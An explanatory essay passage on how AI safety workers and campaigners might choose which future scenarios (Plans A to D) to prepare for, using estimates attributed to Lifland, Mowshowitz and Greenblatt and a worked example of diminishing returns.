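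Planning for a lucky future in AI can make the other futures worse, for example by starting a fight with China. A card player who needs the right card to win doesn't face this risk, because every other card means defeat anyway. The card player also knows what is in the deck, whereas people planning for AI can assume too much luck. Mowshowitz accepts that any successful plan will need some unlikely events, but says a good one shouldn't rely on too many specific ones. Three independent lucky breaks with a 30% chance each have less than a 3% chance of all happening.

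The best future to specialise in depends on what a person can influence. On Lifland's figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 percentage points, compared with only 0.15 for a shift from Plan D to Plan C. A political campaigner should therefore prefer Plan A unless Plan C is more than three times as easy to promote.

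For a safety researcher, the comparison may be reversed. The same estimates allow for only about 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D, compared with a million under Plan A. One more year would add 0.5% to the total under Plan D and a millionth under Plan A. This supports Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on Plans C and D, at least for people who could work inside the companies.

A specialised plan can still include guidance for cases where its assumptions fail. According to *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, the roadmap is aimed at a responsible company in Plan C but includes many notes on which decisions should change if events turn out differently.

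Spreading out makes more sense for the field as a whole, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve the most. Suppose that 200 people can prepare for two futures, one with a 60% chance and the other with a 20% chance. In each, the first 100 people cut the risk by 4 points and the next 100 cut it by only 1. The expected reduction is then:

All 200 prepare for the likelier future: 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 points

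100 prepare for each: 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2 points

All 200 people can specialise, as long as they don't all choose the same future. Once 100 people are preparing for the more likely future, the next 100 do more good by preparing for the other, even though it is only a third as likely.
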